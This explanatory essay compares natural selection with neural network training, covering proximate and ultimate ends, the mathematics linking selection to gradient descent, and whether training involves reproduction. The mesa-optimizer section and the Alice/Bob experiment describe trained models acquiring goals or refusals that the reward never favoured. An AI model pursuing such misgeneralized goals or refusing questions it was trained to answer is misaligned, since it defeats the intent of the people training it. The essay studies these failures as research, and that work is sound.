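# How training differs from evolution, and what this means for the ends of trained AI systems

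## What is the difference between an end of evolution and an end of an organism?

Natural selection and the training of neural networks both build complicated systems without anyone designing the parts. Selection built animals, some of which want things, and training builds today's AI systems. Many writers on AI have used what biologists know about selection to guess what a trained system will end up pursuing. The comparison depends on a distinction biologists draw between why selection favoured a trait and what an animal with that trait wants.

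An end is what a thing is for, or what an agent aims at. Every end belongs to a level, which is the process or system that has it: selection, an organism, a training process, or a trained network. An end at one level is not necessarily an end at another.

### Selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that happens when individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit the differences. The geneticist Richard Lewontin summarized Darwin with these conditions. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* quotes Darwin's own version from the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, in which even a slight variation tends to preserve its bearer if it is "in any degree profitable".

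Small advantages add up over generations. Suppose one animal in a hundred carries a variant, carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring than the rest, and every offspring of a carrier inherits it. Carriers will make up half the population after about 94 generations, even if no animal wants this or knows about it.

Fitness is expected success in leaving copies or descendants. The word "expected" excludes luck, since an animal killed young by lightning may have been as fit as its surviving twin. Biologists and philosophers still argue about the exact definition. Inclusive fitness also counts an organism's effects on its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when rB > C, where r is their relatedness, B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and C is the number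 of offspring the helper gives up. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the help has to yield more than two extra nieces or nephews for each child the helper gives up.

### Proximate and ultimate

Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, gave four answers to why a warbler in New Hampshire started flying south on the night of 25 August, and he considered them equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Its species has acquired genes that make it respond to the right cues, and the screech owl nesting next to it lacks these genes. The hours of daylight had dropped below a certain level, which had made the bird ready to migrate. Finally, a mass of cold air came through that day.

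Mayr called the daylight and the cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes of the migration. The ultimate causes were the winter food shortage and the bird's genetic constitution, which selection had incorporated into the species over thousands of generations. He thought many heated arguments in biology came from two people answering different questions. In one of his examples, older writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb replied that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes it grow legs, well before it could live on land. Loeb had found a proximate cause, which did not refute the ultimate explanation.

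Mayr also argued that individuals can act purposefully because they carry a program, and he counted a programmed computer as an individual in this sense. Natural selection, he wrote, is "definitely not" purposive. An end of evolution, or the ultimate end of a trait, is the effect that explains why selection favoured the trait, though nothing in the process of selection represents that effect or steers towards it. An end of an organism, or proximate end, is what the organism itself pursues when it acts.

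Biologists do not always distinguish an end of evolution from an end of an organism. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) examines the common habit of describing an organism as an agent whose overall goal is to maximise its fitness. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may explain this by saying that they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha thinks the bee does not really want anything, and that "goal" here refers to the evolutionary function of the behaviour. He defends the habit as useful but warns that careless use can lead people to mistake an ultimate explanation for a proximate one.

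### The taste for sugar

The liking for sugar is a convenient example because researchers know a fair amount about both its ultimate and proximate causes. The usual ultimate explanation, given in *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006), is that sugar contains calories, so sweetness is a sign of energy that an animal can readily use, and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Ancestors who liked ripe fruit therefore ate better. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* adds that the liking probably also draws infants to breast milk.

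Nobody watched this selection happen, so the evidence for it comes from comparing species. Cats eat only meat and are indifferent to sugar. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, found that one of the two genes for the cat's sweet receptor is broken. It lacks 247 base pairs, which were also missing in six other domestic cats, a tiger and a cheetah. The gene has since accumulated other mutations, which suggests that selection no longer maintains it. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* reports that several other strict meat-eaters lost sweet taste independently. Birds lost the same gene long ago, but hummingbirds, which live on nectar, detect sugar with a receptor that originally detected amino acids. The ability to taste sugar seems to disappear and return along with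 sugar in the diet. In cats, it is less clear whether the change in diet or the broken gene came first, since Li and colleagues think the broken gene was itself an important event in their becoming carnivores.

The proximate cause is a liking for sweetness, which newborn babies already show in their faces, before they know anything about calories. Reed and McDaniel note that people may seek out sweetness because it is pleasant and soothing, whatever its nutritional value. For most of human history this made little difference, because highly concentrated sweet food was scarce. Now someone with an artificially sweetened drink gets the sweetness they wanted but almost none of the energy that explains why people want it. Antifreeze is also sweet, but it is poisonous and kills dogs.

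Experiments on mice suggest that an eater may want more than sweetness. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* describes mice that could choose between sugar and an equally sweet sweetener without calories, and came to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. The preference depends on nerves running from the gut to the brain. When researchers silenced those nerves, the mice no longer developed the preference but kept their inborn attraction to sweetness. The gut nerves also respond to a glucose-like molecule that the body cannot burn, so the preference, like the attraction to sweetness, is a response to something that usually accompanies energy. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the animal experiments do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat. In either case, a desire for sugar with calories is very different from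 a desire for descendants.

### What a trait is for

Philosophers have a more exact term for the ultimate side, the selected-effect function. A trait's selected-effect function is the past effect that explains why the trait is there now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces the idea to Larry Wright, who proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, the definition implies that the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Karen Neander's 1991 definition avoids the problem by requiring selection. On her account, a body part's function is whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused selection to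 favour the genes behind them.

A trait can have a function in this sense without currently performing it. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why biologists can call it defective. Likewise, the function of a sweet tooth is still to get energy, even in someone who drinks only diet cola.

Functions and goals also apply to different things. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down as the daylight changes, and Wright observed that experiments with artificial light can show that they are tracking light intensity. He thought the function of this movement was to maintain a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. On both accounts,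 the plankton follow the light but benefit from something else that varies with it.

A taste for sugar leads animals to eat it, which gives them energy, which helps them survive and have offspring. Each step helps to explain why selection favoured the taste, and Okasha notes that picking out one of them as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The beneficiary of a trait also need not be the organism that has it. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy all sperm bearing a Y. The flies produce far fewer sperm as a result, but the chromosome spreads. The ultimate end of destroying the sperm is to spread the chromosome, and it would be wrong to ascribe that end to the fly, even figuratively.

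### Wanting something for its own sake

If selection favoured a desire because it aided reproduction, does the animal want the thing in order to reproduce? The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson offered a way to answer this in *Unto Others* (1998), a book about whether people are ever truly unselfish. By their definition, which Brunero quotes in *The Philosophical Forum*, a person wants M solely as a means to E only if the person wants M, wants E, and wants M only because they believe it will help bring about E.

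A baby wants something sweet, but it does not want descendants and has no belief connecting sugar with descendants. So its desire for sweetness is not instrumental to a goal of reproducing, even if reproduction explains why babies have the desire. That explanation is about the baby's ancestors, while an instrumental desire requires the baby itself to connect sweetness with a further goal.

A desire is terminal when the agent wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental when the agent wants it as a means to something else. (Sober and Wilson call terminal desires "ultimate", but these differ from Mayr's ultimate causes, which lie outside the animal's mind.) The desire for sweetness may be terminal for the eater, even though it evolved because it helped the eater's ancestors leave offspring. If the eater wants sweetness only for the pleasure it brings, then pleasure is the terminal end,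 and leaving offspring is still not one of the eater's reasons.

Sober and Wilson were mainly interested in parents. A mother might want her child to do well for the child's sake, or only because a thriving child makes her feel good. Either desire would lead her to look after the child, and selection could favour either because the child carries the mother's genes. They argued that direct concern for the child would produce this care more reliably. Whether or not they were right, knowing why selection favoured parental care is not enough to determine which of these desires a parent has.

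An organism can still want something as a means to reproduction. A couple trying for a baby, for example, may change what they eat to help them conceive. But evidence about their ancestors isn't enough to show that this is their reason, so we need evidence about the couple themselves.

### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a large calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have many billions of them. Engineers choose a training objective, a quantity that the training procedure computes, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to improve it.

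A language model's training begins with pretraining on text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next and computes a loss, a number that is high when the prediction was bad. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and 0.5 gives about 0.7.

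The procedure next works out the gradient: for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss,

θ_new = θ_old − η × ∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step. This is gradient descent. A training run repeats the step a great many times, each time on a fresh batch of text.

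Developers then usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the network acts and the procedure scores what it did. One complete attempt at a task, such as a game, a conversation or an afternoon of programming, is called an episode. The score, called the reward, is a number that may come from a program that checks the answer or from another model that predicts human ratings. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. The training objective is now the expected total reward per episode.

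Nothing in this description mentions what the network wants, or whether it wants anything.

### The mapping from evolution to training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) brought the biological distinction into machine learning in the form that many later discussions use. It separates what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, the system optimises for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it doesn't optimise for anything. Some trained networks, however, might search through possible actions for those that score well by some internal standard. The paper calls such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below", and its internal standard the "mesa-objective". It calls the training process the "base optimizer" and the measure that training improves the "base objective".

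Evolution is their illustration. Roughly speaking, it selects organisms for inclusive fitness. Most organisms, plants for instance, merely carry out responses that selection has shaped, but humans plan, and they plan for things other than the frequency of their genes. Some decide not to have children. Set side by side, the terms line up like this:

| In biology | In training | Term in Hubinger and colleagues |
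|---|---|---|
| natural selection | gradient descent | base optimizer |
| inclusive fitness | training objective | base objective |
| an organism that plans | a trained network that plans | mesa-optimizer |
| its desires | its learned goal | mesa-objective |

The objectives can differ because training scores what a network does and does not directly measure why it does it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door during training happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" then produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently seek out the red objects instead, much as a taste for sweetness can lead someone to a diet drink.

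They also suggest why selection would produce desires for such stand-ins. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. An inborn dislike of pain protects the child with far less reasoning. Early humans also could not have learned from their senses that DNA existed, so they would have needed an inborn model of DNA to want to spread it.

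How much weight can the mapping bear? Its own authors were modest, calling it "an evocative analogy" that they did not expect to survive intense scrutiny. They pointed out one difference themselves: evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, while deep learning sets the parameters of the network directly. Others have put more weight on it, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who draw on human evolution in arguing that powerful AI systems will acquire goals nobody intended. Whether it can carry that weight depends on what four differences between training and selection do to it:

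- **No reproducing population.** Selection needs individuals that leave offspring. In an ordinary training run there is one network, and it has none.
- **One parameter trajectory.** A species tries out many variants at once, and most of them die out. Training moves a single set of parameters along a single path, one small step after another.
- **Direct credit assignment.** Credit assignment means working out which part of a system was responsible for a result and changing that part. Selection acts on whole organisms, so a harmful gene can spread in good company. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every parameter.
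- **A reward signal during learning.** Selection does not rewrite an animal's genes after a bad decision. Reinforcement learning changes the network in response to its own behaviour, again and again, which looks more like an animal learning from food and pain than like a species evolving.

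## How similar are natural selection and gradient descent as mathematics?

Simple versions of natural selection and gradient descent move in the same direction on average, even though only gradient descent calculates which way to move. The proofs are short enough to follow step by step, but the match requires leaving out a good deal of biology.

### Mutate, test, keep or discard

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied perhaps the simplest way to train a network by evolution. Each step starts with a single network, adds a small random number to each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and recomputes the loss U. If the loss has not risen, the mutated network replaces the old one. If the loss has risen by ΔU, the mutated network replaces the old one only with probability e^(−βΔU). Physicists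 call this the Metropolis rule. With a large β, the rule rejects nearly every mutation that raises the loss.

This procedure never computes a gradient, but it follows one. Take a single parameter on a slope g, so that raising the parameter by ε raises the loss by about gε. Mutations of +ε and −ε are equally likely. The procedure always accepts the downhill one, −ε. It accepts the uphill one with probability e^(−βgε), which is close to 1 − βgε when that exponent is small. The average move for the pair is therefore

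½ × [−ε + ε(1 − βgε)] = −½βgε².

The average of ε² is σ², so the average move is −(βσ²/2) × g. That is gradient descent with a step size, or learning rate, of βσ²/2. Whitelam and colleagues derive the same formula for every parameter of a network of any design, with random noise of variance σ² added at each step.

With β = 10 and σ = 0.1, the learning rate is 10 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.05. On a slope of 0.1, the average move is 0.005 per step, while the random part of a step is typically about 0.1, twenty times larger. But the average moves add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random parts add up only in proportion to its square root. On a steady slope, the two totals are about equal after 400 steps, and after that the downhill drift is larger.

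The formula is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations. On a slope of 1, with the same β and σ, a typical mutation changes the loss enough to make the approximation inaccurate. The formula gives an average move of 0.05, but the true average is about 0.026. If β is infinite, the procedure accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, and the average move instead has length σ/√(2π), about 0.04 here, however steep the slope.

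To check the result, Whitelam and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a sine wave. One had 90 parameters, and another had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average over many runs lay close to it. In a noisier test with a finite β, single runs looked little like gradient descent, though the average of 1,000 runs still followed it.

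The result is about trial and error more than about evolution as biologists mean it. The network competes only with a slightly altered copy of itself, and Whitelam and colleagues stress that "a population of individuals is not required". They add that schemes in which populations of networks exchange information, or in which the network's design also mutates, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

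### Growing shares

A different piece of mathematics does describe a population. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread among individuals who interact, and its central formula is the replicator equation:

rate of change of a type's share = share × (its payoff − the average payoff).

A type with an above-average payoff grows, and a type with a below-average payoff shrinks.

The same equation turns up in reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action. Networks commonly compute a score for each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e^score. It follows from this definition that

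rate of change of a probability = probability × (rate of change of its score − the average such rate),

where the average gives each answer a weight equal to its probability. So if every score rises at a rate equal to its answer's reward, the probabilities obey the replicator equation, with reward in place of payoff.

Natural policy gradient makes the scores rise in exactly this way. Policy-gradient methods change a policy in the direction that increases expected reward, and the "natural" version measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than how far it moves the scores. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that with softmax this gives the replicator equation exactly. Suppose a network gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and they earn rewards of 1 and 0. The average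 reward is 0.5, so the good answer's probability changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25, and the bad answer's at 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25.

The plain gradient gives only +0.125 and −0.125. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out that it multiplies each score's update by the current probability of that answer, so the scores of rare answers change slowly. When the good answer has a probability of 0.01, the plain gradient raises that probability about fifty times more slowly than the replicator equation does. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and about 54 under the plain gradient.

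Hennes and colleagues use the game of matching pennies to demonstrate the problem. Two players each show heads or tails, and the learner wins if they match. The opponent showed heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. A learner using the plain gradient was slow to switch, because by then it hardly played tails. When the researchers added a third option that always forfeited the round, this learner's losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. A learner using a step-by-step version of the replicator equation kept these losses nearly constant.

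Other learning rules also come close to the replicator equation. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds it in an idealised, continuous-time version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the equation as the limit that standard learning rules approach when their steps shrink to zero, and credits a theorem of this kind to Börgers and Sarin (1997).

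The match is exact only if every answer has its own freely adjustable score. In a real network, each parameter affects many answers to many questions. Hennes and colleagues' algorithm corrects the gradient only at the softmax and uses the ordinary gradient for the rest of the network. Also, *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that the replicator equation follows a gradient only in special cases. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the payoff for playing rock depends on how many others play paper, and the shares of the three moves can circle indefinitely without any overall improvement.

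### Selection under looser rules

A similar proof works without the Metropolis rule, which does not describe how animals survive. Suppose a genome is a list of continuous numbers, like a network's parameters, and a fixed function f gives each genome a fitness score. A parent leaves a clone and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. The mutant's chance of becoming the next parent depends only on how its score compares with the clone's, and rises with its advantage.

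Suppose fitness increases towards the north, and equal numbers of mutants move one unit north, south, east and west. They beat the clone with probabilities 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively. Of the winning mutants, 30 per cent moved north, 20 per cent south, 25 per cent east and 25 per cent west. The east and west moves cancel, so the average move is a tenth of a unit due north, straight up the fitness slope. Any rule that favours fitter mutants gives this direction, but the length of the average step depends on the rule.

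The proof extends to a larger population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises. It can also cover many mutations spreading at once, if interbreeding mixes the genes thoroughly and the mutations are too small to change one another's value.

Selection in this model moves in the same direction as gradient descent, but its step size does not quite match. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a learning rate that engineers choose, while in the selection model the multiplier can itself depend on how steep the slope is. Engineers often use variants of gradient descent, such as Adam, that also rescale their steps. This is a fair reason to group selection with gradient descent if the claim is only that both improve things by small local steps. It is a weaker reason if the aim is to predict what training will produce, because these variants differ in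 speed and can arrive at different solutions.

The noise also differs. In ordinary training, it comes from the choice of examples in each batch. Suppose every example pushes two parameters the same way, either both up or both down, and the pushes average out to zero. Every batch then moves the two parameters together. In the selection model, a mutation that raises one and lowers the other is as likely to win as one that raises both, so the two change independently. A more realistic model could make them change together, for example by including wet years that favour two traits and dry years that disfavour both. Real selection plausibly often works like this, but the proof does not cover it.

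Real genomes fit the assumptions loosely. They consist of discrete letters, and some mutations are large, like the deletion in the cat's sweet-receptor gene. Fitness also isn't a fixed function of the genome. When females are scarce, parents who have mostly daughters tend to have more grandchildren, but this advantage disappears as daughters become common. Training is more similar to this when a network learns by playing against copies of itself, because its own progress changes which moves are good.

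The proof is also not strong evidence of a special similarity between evolution and training, because almost any method that tries small random changes and favours the better ones will drift along the gradient. Mutations in the model have no preferred direction and are too small for the curvature of f to matter, so only the slope can make one direction better than another.

### A population and a single path

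The selection model also leaves out the splitting of populations. Where fitness rises in two opposite directions, lineages may diverge and eventually become separate species. The proof excludes this by assuming that genes mix thoroughly. This may matter little for predicting a trained network, since one network cannot split into species either. But it means that selection resembles gradient descent in the proof partly because the model omits something populations can do.

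Selection depends on differences between the variants in a population. Under the replicator equation with fixed payoffs, the average payoff rises at a rate equal to the variance of the payoffs. In the two-answer example, the rate and the variance are both 0.25. When the good answer reaches a probability of 0.99, the rate falls to about 0.01, and it would be zero if all variants had the same payoff. Selection uses up these differences, and mutation has to supply more. *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) describes the replicator dynamics as a compromise between raising average fitness and preserving diversity.

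Gradient descent needs no other networks to compare with, because the gradient shows which way to move from a single point. Each step overwrites the old parameters, so no alternatives remain unless the engineers saved a copy. If the climate changes, a population may already contain a rare variant that can spread at once, while a network has to adapt through further training from its current parameters. A network's policy still contains a range of possible answers, though whether these count as a population is a separate question.

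Populations and single networks also differ in how they get out of a poor solution. The loss can be pictured as a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge. (Biologists usually draw fitness as height, so they speak of crossing a valley between two peaks.) Gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise stops at the bottom of the first valley it enters. Whitelam and colleagues' procedure can climb if β is finite. With β = 10, it accepts a single mutation that raises the loss by 0.1 about 37 per cent of the time, but one that raises it by 1 only about once in 22,000 tries. If β is infinite, it never climbs, so it may never find the deepest valley.

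In ordinary training, each batch gives a slightly different loss, so a point at the bottom of a valley for one batch may be on a slope for the next. According to Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, this noise helps networks avoid getting trapped and find solutions that are good enough for the whole dataset. A population can also avoid getting trapped because some of its members can carry harmful mutations without the rest getting worse. Suppose two mutations are each slightly harmful alone but useful together. If one animal in ten thousand carries the first mutation, a population of a million has a hundred carriers, and any of them might acquire the second mutation or mate with an animal that has it.

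A single path also depends on the order of events. Suppose one batch pulls a parameter towards +1, another pulls it towards −1, and each step covers half the remaining distance. Starting from 0, the parameter ends at −0.25 if the +1 batch comes first and at +0.25 if it comes second. In a landscape with one valley, later training will mostly erase this difference, but if there is a ridge at 0, the two runs may stay in different valleys. Order matters in evolution too, since the first useful mutation to spread can change the value of later ones, but a large population can try many mutations at the same time.

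Whitelam and colleagues' match between evolution and gradient descent concerns the average over many runs, which is a good guide to individual runs only while they stay fairly close together. If half the runs enter one valley and half enter another, their average parameters may describe a network that no run produced, on the ridge between the valleys.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove a related result about a policy that mixes several fixed ways of behaving, two of which tie for the highest reward. The replicator equation preserves the ratio between the probabilities of those two, while the plain gradient increases any lead that one had at the start. For example, suppose two equally good answers begin with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a worse answer begins at 0.5. By the time the worse answer has fallen to 0.01, the replicator equation has brought the good ones to about 0.59 and 0.40,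 while the plain gradient has brought them to about 0.82 and 0.17. Both good answers earn the same reward, so the larger gap comes entirely from where training began. The result is for a toy model with only a few adjustable numbers, and it does not show how strongly large networks depend on accidents early in training.

### What the same motion leaves open

These results show that selection and gradient descent can both climb the same slope in small steps, without foresight or any representation of where they are going. Gradient descent's use of calculus therefore does not make it a wholly different kind of process, and is not a good objection to the analogy between evolution and training.

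The mathematical similarity between natural selection and gradient descent does not show what goal a trained network has. In the maze with red doors, heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward. The replicator equation depends only on each behaviour's share and payoff, so it leaves the ratio between the two unchanged. The plain gradient may favour one of them, but only because that behaviour started with a larger share.

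Barzdukas and colleagues made two behaviours diverge in this way in a small language model. They trained the model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when a question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were otherwise the same. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on the A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the B questions. Training on the B questions had the reverse effect.

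The reward explains why the model became Alice, but Alice's refusals on B questions earned no reward. The model acquired them because earlier training had tied them to the behaviour that did. The researchers built this combination on purpose and do not expect naturally arising failures to look much like it. It still shows that a process can steadily increase reward and leave a network with dispositions that the reward never favoured.

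The same equations also describe things that have no ends. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their derivation from the physics of a particle that drifts down a slope of potential energy while random forces jostle it. The particle goes downhill for the same mathematical reason as the network, and nobody thinks that going downhill is its function or its goal. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) gives an even more general formula, which covers natural selection, several kinds of gradient descent and the way probabilities are updated on evidence. Because the formula fits all of these, it cannot be what distinguishes processes that give things functions from processes that do not.

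On Neander's definition, a part's function depends on its ancestry, but an equation for how the parameters change does not include ancestry. For example, Whitelam and colleagues' network would follow the same path on average whether we described each accepted mutation as the birth of a new network or as a change to the old one.

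## Does anything reproduce during training?

If a part's function depends on its ancestry, as Neander holds, it matters whether anything in training has ancestors. Some forms of training have better candidates for parents and offspring than others.

### What selection requires

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, quotes a fuller version of Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in number of offspring. In this version, offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and the differences in number of offspring may appear only some generations later.

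The conditions do not require genes or random variation. Godfrey-Smith thinks evolution by natural selection can happen even when new variants tend to be improvements, though selection may then explain less of the result. He also sees no important theoretical difference between natural selection and selection by human breeders. So training could involve selection even though gradient updates tend to reduce the loss and engineers choose the objective.

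The three conditions do not quite guarantee that a population will change. Suppose two large animals leave three offspring between them, one of which happens to be small, and two small animals leave one small offspring. The large animals did better, and offspring mostly resemble their parents, but the new generation again has two of each. The Price equation, which *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter by Godfrey-Smith, presents as a general description of evolution, separates the two effects:

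change in the average trait = covariance between trait and relative number of offspring + average change from parent to offspring,

where parents with more offspring count for more in the last term. If large animals have size 2 and small ones size 1, the first term is +0.25 and the second is −0.25. Only the first term represents differences in reproduction.

Some philosophers would relax the conditions. *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022), for example, argues that selection does not require heredity. Godfrey-Smith treats selection as a matter of degree. He calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and considers some clearer cases than others. A review of his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three of his measures: how reliable inheritance is, how far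 reproductive success depends on an individual's own features, and whether small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends his claim that members also compete to reproduce in the clearest cases.

All of this assumes that we can recognise reproduction. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) starts from a three-part test. Something new must come into existence, particular existing individuals must be mainly responsible for it, and it must be of the same kind as they are. The test is meant to distinguish reproduction from the growth of one individual.

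### Parameters and circuits

A circuit is a group of parameters that together carry out an identifiable part of a network's calculation. Circuits and parameters vary, but in an ordinary training run none of them reproduces. Each step changes the values of existing parameters without making copies of them.

We could instead treat the network before each step as the parent of the network after it. Each generation then has one member with exactly one offspring, so reproductive success doesn't vary within a generation. If a parameter moves from 0.30 to 0.32, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the whole change of 0.02 is in the second term. Described this way, gradient descent on a single network produces systematically improved offspring without selection between parents.

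Circuits can still displace one another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which a network learned to add as a clock does, so that nine plus five makes two. The network first memorised its examples, and got all of them right but did badly on new sums. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a method that also worked on new sums, and it then lost the memorised answers. The general circuit outlasted the memorising one but did not copy itself. Godfrey-Smith calls change due only to differences in survival "culling", and thinks it is part of evolution by natural selection but not enough for it.

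### Sampled answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model often produces several answers to the same question. Suppose it produces eight, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common method gives each correct answer a credit of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, then adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. These answers vary and differ in success. They also compete, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

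Heredity is hard to find in training. *Evolution and Natural Selection* distinguishes processes in which successful variants reproduce from those in which a central mechanism retains them. It puts trial-and-error learning in the second group because "a successful behavior does not make more behaviors". A rewarded answer does not make more answers either. Training changes the network, and the network produces the later answers, much as bone marrow produces red blood cells that do not descend from one another.

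In a looser sense, answers do have descendants. Rewarding an answer makes the network more likely to use whatever method that answer used, so later answers owe some of their features to earlier ones. Similarly, we count a mother's heart and her child's heart as part of one lineage, even though the mother's heart does not build the child's. But many changes in a network's behaviour don't have even this kind of ancestry. When Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded correct answers to the A questions, their model also began refusing nearly all the B questions, although none of the rewarded answers was a refusal.

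Rewarding answers does share one important feature with selection. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection helps create new traits by making their precursors common, which gives mutation more chances to complete them. Suppose a hard problem needs two unusual steps, and a model tries each one independently in 1 answer out of 100. It will combine them in about 1 answer out of 10,000. If rewards on easier problems make the first step appear in half of answers, the model will combine them in about 1 out of 200.

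In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next word and the procedure raises that word's probability, so it doesn't even involve trying out different words and keeping the successful ones. This is more like reading that Paris is the capital of France than guessing cities until one is right.

### Checkpoints and model versions

During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. If they keep the best of ten and delete the rest, that is culling again. If they start new training runs from the one they kept, the case for reproduction is better, since each run produces a model that derives from a particular earlier model and is of the same kind.

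Copying a model's parameters to more servers could also be growth. Biologists have the same problem with plants. What looks like a forest of quaking aspens may be thousands of trunks growing from one root system, and every Red Delicious apple tree derives from a single tree in Iowa. Some biologists count such a group as one scattered individual. Daniel Janzen took this view of dandelions that make seeds without sex, and compared all the plants of one clone to a very large tree that has not grown a trunk. On his view, a thousand servers running the same parameters would be one large model. Godfrey-Smith prefers a permissive account, in which many processes resemble reproduction and affect evolution in different ways.

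If new versions count as offspring, the speed at which they appear can matter as much as their number. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every two days. Every individual has two offspring, but after four days a founder of the fast type has 16 descendants and a founder of the slow type has 4. Similarly, a model that outsiders can download and adapt in a week may spread faster than one that takes months to adapt.

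Model versions are therefore closer to a Darwinian population than circuits or sampled answers are, but they are still not a very clear case. There are few of them, and their success depends heavily on things other than their own features, such as price and the developer's reach. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article raises the same doubt about applying Darwinism to culture, because how widely a tune spreads depends a good deal on the record company's access to advertising and distribution.

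### Training with real populations

Some training methods do use populations whose members reproduce. *Mathematical Structure of Coordination between Individual Learning and Populational Evolution* (Nakashima, 2021) analyses a method in which each member of a population runs an ordinary optimisation algorithm, such as gradient descent, and members multiply or disappear depending on how well they perform. The method does better than running the same algorithm in parallel without replication, and on certain objectives it converges faster than gradient descent alone.

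In population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, several networks train at once. From time to time, the procedure overwrites a poorly performing network with the parameters of a better one and slightly alters the copied training settings, such as the learning rate. This meets Lewontin's conditions, because the networks vary, pass on their parameters and settings, and compete for a fixed number of places. However, the parameters also change by gradient descent between rounds of copying.

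Evolution strategies resemble Darwinian evolution less than their name suggests. The procedure makes many copies of one network, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores them all. It then moves the original network towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues used this method to fine-tune all the parameters of multi-billion-parameter language models, with only about 30 noisy copies at each step.

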